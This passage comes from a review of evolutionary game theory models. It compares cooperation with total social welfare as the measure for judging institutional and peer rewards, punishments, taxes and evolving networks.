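Reward does very well by this measure. They prove that a sufficiently efficient reward gives at least as much welfare, at every level of spending, as a punishment with the same effect on its target's payoff. In the example with 50 individuals, the reward has an efficiency of 0.7, above the required 0.48. If reward and punishment are equally efficient, an efficiency of 0.09 is enough in a population of 100. They also found that the best amount of punishment was often zero, and used a b/c of 25 to get a case where it was not.

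When mutation is rare, however, the population spends nearly all its time in the uniform states. In the example, with a selection strength of 0.5, the whole population produces about 98% of the time under either incentive. Long-run welfare averages 23.8 with the reward and 47.4 with the punishment, out of a possible 50, because the institution has to pay 50 rewards in every round but rarely has anyone to punish.

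Leaving out the uniform states also makes a long contest look better than a short one. Under strong selection, Nguyen and colleagues find that the best reward is either zero or close to the one that exactly cancels the producers' disadvantage, at which producers win only half of the contests. If selection is extremely strong, a slightly larger reward makes them win almost every time, but for a population of 100 the formulas then give about 40% less welfare, because the contest ends sooner and fewer rounds are counted. The proof that reward beats punishment is therefore informative about populations in transition, or perhaps those that frequent mutation keeps mixed, but it does not settle which incentive is better for a population that has mostly stopped changing.

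By either measure, a reward that cancels the producers' disadvantage wastes more than production creates if the reward's efficiency is below (c(N − 1) + b)/(Nb), which is close to c/b in a large population. With b = 2 and c = 1, the reward is not worth paying if more than about half of the money is lost before it reaches the producers.

An institution that tries to save money may also spend too little to maximise welfare. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, simulated 10,000 individuals playing a prisoner's dilemma on a grid. In one scheme, the institution rewarded only cooperators with fewer than a set number of cooperating neighbours. When that number was three, the cheapest way to get more than 90% of the population to cooperate was a reward of about 2.6 per individual, but welfare was highest at about 3.0. Such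 a scheme also avoids much of the permanent cost shown in the table, because it stops paying a cooperator once enough of its neighbours cooperate.

For well-mixed populations, the 2025 paper reports that minimising cost and maximising welfare lead to the same reward when efficiency is exactly 1 and selection is strong enough, and to slightly different rewards when efficiency is below 1. Above 1, welfare rises without limit as the institution spends more. The 2026 analysis also finds this for very large rewards, but shows that under strong selection welfare can rise, fall and rise again as the reward increases.

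### When the enforcers evolve too

The institutional models above contain only cooperators and defectors. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds two more types, both of which cooperate. Punishers also give up some of their own payoff to lower that of each defector they meet, and rewarders give up some of theirs to raise that of each cooperator they meet. An institution can reward or punish any of the four types.

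On a grid of 10,000 individuals, punishers increased cooperation most and rewarders increased welfare most, which agrees with the 2024 result. The finding about welfare is partly built into the model. If an individual gives up 0.6 to change another's payoff by 3, each punishment lowers the total payoff by 3.6 and each reward raises it by 2.4. Such a reward is itself a prosocial act, so it adds to welfare even if it changes nobody's behaviour.

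Institutional rewards for punishers and rewarders raised both cooperation and welfare. Rewarding plain cooperators did almost nothing, and rewarding them along with other recipients generally reduced cooperation. Of the institutional punishments, only punishing defectors helped, while punishing punishers brought cooperation close to zero.

Rewarding plain cooperators did not help in these simulations, but the institution spent only 1 per target, while a defector earns 2 more than a cooperator does from a cooperating neighbour. A larger subsidy might work, so the result does not contradict the other analyses, in which a large enough reward for cooperators always lets them win.

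The incentives also failed to sustain cooperation in most of these simulations. When peer rewards and punishments cost 0.6 and had an effect of 1 or less, cooperation almost disappeared, whatever the institution did. With an effect of 3, the best institutional punishment policy kept less than a third of the initial cooperators, who had made up three quarters of the population. The loss in these cases comes mainly from defection, and the cost of enforcement adds to it.

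### Who pays the institution

The institutions discussed so far spend money from outside the population. *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that has to raise its own budget. The government taxes everyone's income at a fixed rate and pays a bonus to those it identifies as cooperators. It identifies them correctly with probability p. Each individual plays a prisoner's dilemma with four random others. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

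If a share f of the population cooperates, the bonus that makes cooperating as attractive as defecting is

4(1 + f)/(2p − 1).

With perfect identification, the bonus has to rise from 4 when cooperators are rare to 8 when everyone cooperates. With an accuracy of 0.8, it has to rise from 6.7 to 13.3. Each increase in cooperation therefore needs a larger bonus for every cooperator, including those already cooperating.

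The tax and bonus alone don't reduce welfare. If identification were perfect and free, everyone would earn 12 from the game and 8 from the bonus, pay 40% of the 20 in tax, and end up with 12 again. The loss comes from administration, in which Vaccario and colleagues include the cost of identifying cooperators, which grows with accuracy, and the cost of repairing the damage that defectors do. These costs make perfect cooperation impossible, but a government that adjusts its accuracy to the current level of cooperation can still reach a high level.

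Experiments with people also give some support to the idea that punishment can raise cooperation without making people richer. Grimalda, Pondorfer and Tracer (2016), in *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment*, ran cooperation games in a foraging society. Depending on the arrangement, participants could punish non-cooperators, build a good reputation, or do both. All three arrangements raised cooperation above the baseline, but average earnings rose significantly only when participants could build a reputation but not punish. Gains were lower in both arrangements that allowed punishment.

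### Cooperation that changes its own conditions

Even without rewards or punishments, cooperation can alter the conditions that allowed it to spread. Akçay (2018), in *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, studied this in a model where cooperators effectively produce an ff-good with benefit B and cost C. At each step, a random member of a group of 100 dies and is replaced by the offspring of another, with better-off individuals more likely to reproduce. The newborn links to its parent, to each of the parent's neighbours with one probability, and to everyone else in the group with a different probability.

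If newborns make few random links, neighbours tend to be of the same type and cooperation evolves. Akçay then let the linking probabilities evolve as well. In a cooperative population, almost any extra link brings a benefit, so selection favours individuals who link at random. Their links mix the types, so cooperators lose the advantage of having cooperating neighbours, and cooperation collapses.

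A cost for each link can prevent the collapse because it discourages random linking, but it also reduces what cooperators gain. With B = 2 and C = 0.5, full cooperation yields 1.5 per individual before link costs, whatever the network looks like. If each link costs each of the two individuals it joins 0.4, an average of 3.75 links per individual cancels the whole gain. In Akçay's simulations with B = 2, cooperation was more common at this link cost than when links were free, but average fitness was lower.

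Raising the benefit of cooperation, B, does not reliably help. At moderate to high link costs, increasing B first made cooperation more common and then less common, because it also made random links more attractive. However, cooperation can persist and raise average payoffs if newborns inherit most of their parents' links for some unrelated reason. Each random link then leads to more links in later generations, so a given link cost discourages random links more strongly.

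Link costs did not prevent cooperation from collapsing when producers bore a separate cost for each neighbour, as with a pp-good. If cooperation survives the link cost, the benefit of a link to a cooperator must exceed the combined cost of the link and the good. Adding random links is then also beneficial, which leads to the collapse.

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, model a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs evolve instead of the links. Individuals inherit both their strategies and their payoffs, with occasional mutations. Once cooperation is common, selection favours individuals who put more into it, so both the benefits and the costs of cooperating grow. Higher costs make cheating more tempting, until cooperation collapses. The average payoff can fall even though two cooperators could now earn more from each other than before.

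Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that individuals cooperate 90% of the time. The average payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the stakes grow to b = 6 and c = 3, full cooperation would yield 3, but if individuals now cooperate only half the time, the average payoff falls to 1.5. As in the snowdrift game, the loss comes from too little cooperation, but here earlier cooperation created the temptation to defect.

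### Should welfare replace cooperation as the yardstick?

The review *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2026), by Han, Duong, Perc and four others, argues that welfare should be the main objective when designing interventions. It collects the hidden costs of many mechanisms that promote cooperation and examines when these costs make cooperation and welfare diverge. Much of the case comes from one network of researchers. The Anh Han of Teesside University is an author of the review, the 2024 paper and all three papers by Nguyen and colleagues. Work by Akçay, by Vaccario and colleagues, and by Grimalda and colleagues supports the basic point from outside that network.

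There is a strong case against judging a mechanism only by how much people cooperate. When everyone on a star network produces a wasteful good, cooperation is at its maximum and the total payoff is at its lowest. By definition, this cannot happen in a prisoner's dilemma, so in the models of incentives, cooperation and welfare diverge only because promoting cooperation is costly. An argument for judging mechanisms by welfare that rests on these costs therefore understates the problem, because cooperation can be wasteful even when promoting it costs nothing.

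Counting cooperative acts is easier than measuring welfare because it doesn't require knowing b or c. Grimalda and colleagues could measure earnings because they had set the payoffs themselves. Outside the laboratory, researchers would have to estimate what the helpers gave up and what their help was worth, and a mistake about either could make a loss look like a gain.

A policy can also raise total welfare without increasing cooperation. If each unit spent on rewards gives recipients more than one unit of benefit (an efficiency above 1), an institution maximises welfare by spending as much as it can, even when everyone already cooperates. This result depends on the money coming from outside the population. Vaccario and colleagues avoid this problem by having the government fund its bonuses from taxes.

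The more serious problem is that a total does not show who loses. In the well-mixed models, this hardly matters when everyone cooperates, because all individuals then earn the same and a positive total means that everyone gains. On a heterogeneous network, the total can be positive while most individuals lose, as with an ff-good worth twice its cost on a large star.

When everyone produces, the common pool can spare the leaves of a star their losses without changing the total. Someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to set up the pool and a slight reason not to, because it weakens selection for producers.

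One argument for using total welfare is that it measures how much there is to share. If the total is negative, no way of sharing it can leave everyone better off, so the good fails any of these standards. But a positive total shows only that the winners could compensate the losers. In the models with hubs, selection does not make them do so, and it tends to undo compensation that nobody enforces.

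In their 2026 study of peer incentives, Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding measures of inequality to social welfare. This would help, but the rich club example showed that inequality is a poor guide to how many individuals lose. It would be more direct to report the total together with how many individuals end up worse off than they would have been without any cooperation, and by how much.

On the network of 379 scientists, for instance, an ff-good just above the critical ratio would be a success by both measures, even though it leaves 75 scientists worse off. We would see their losses only by looking at individual payoffs.
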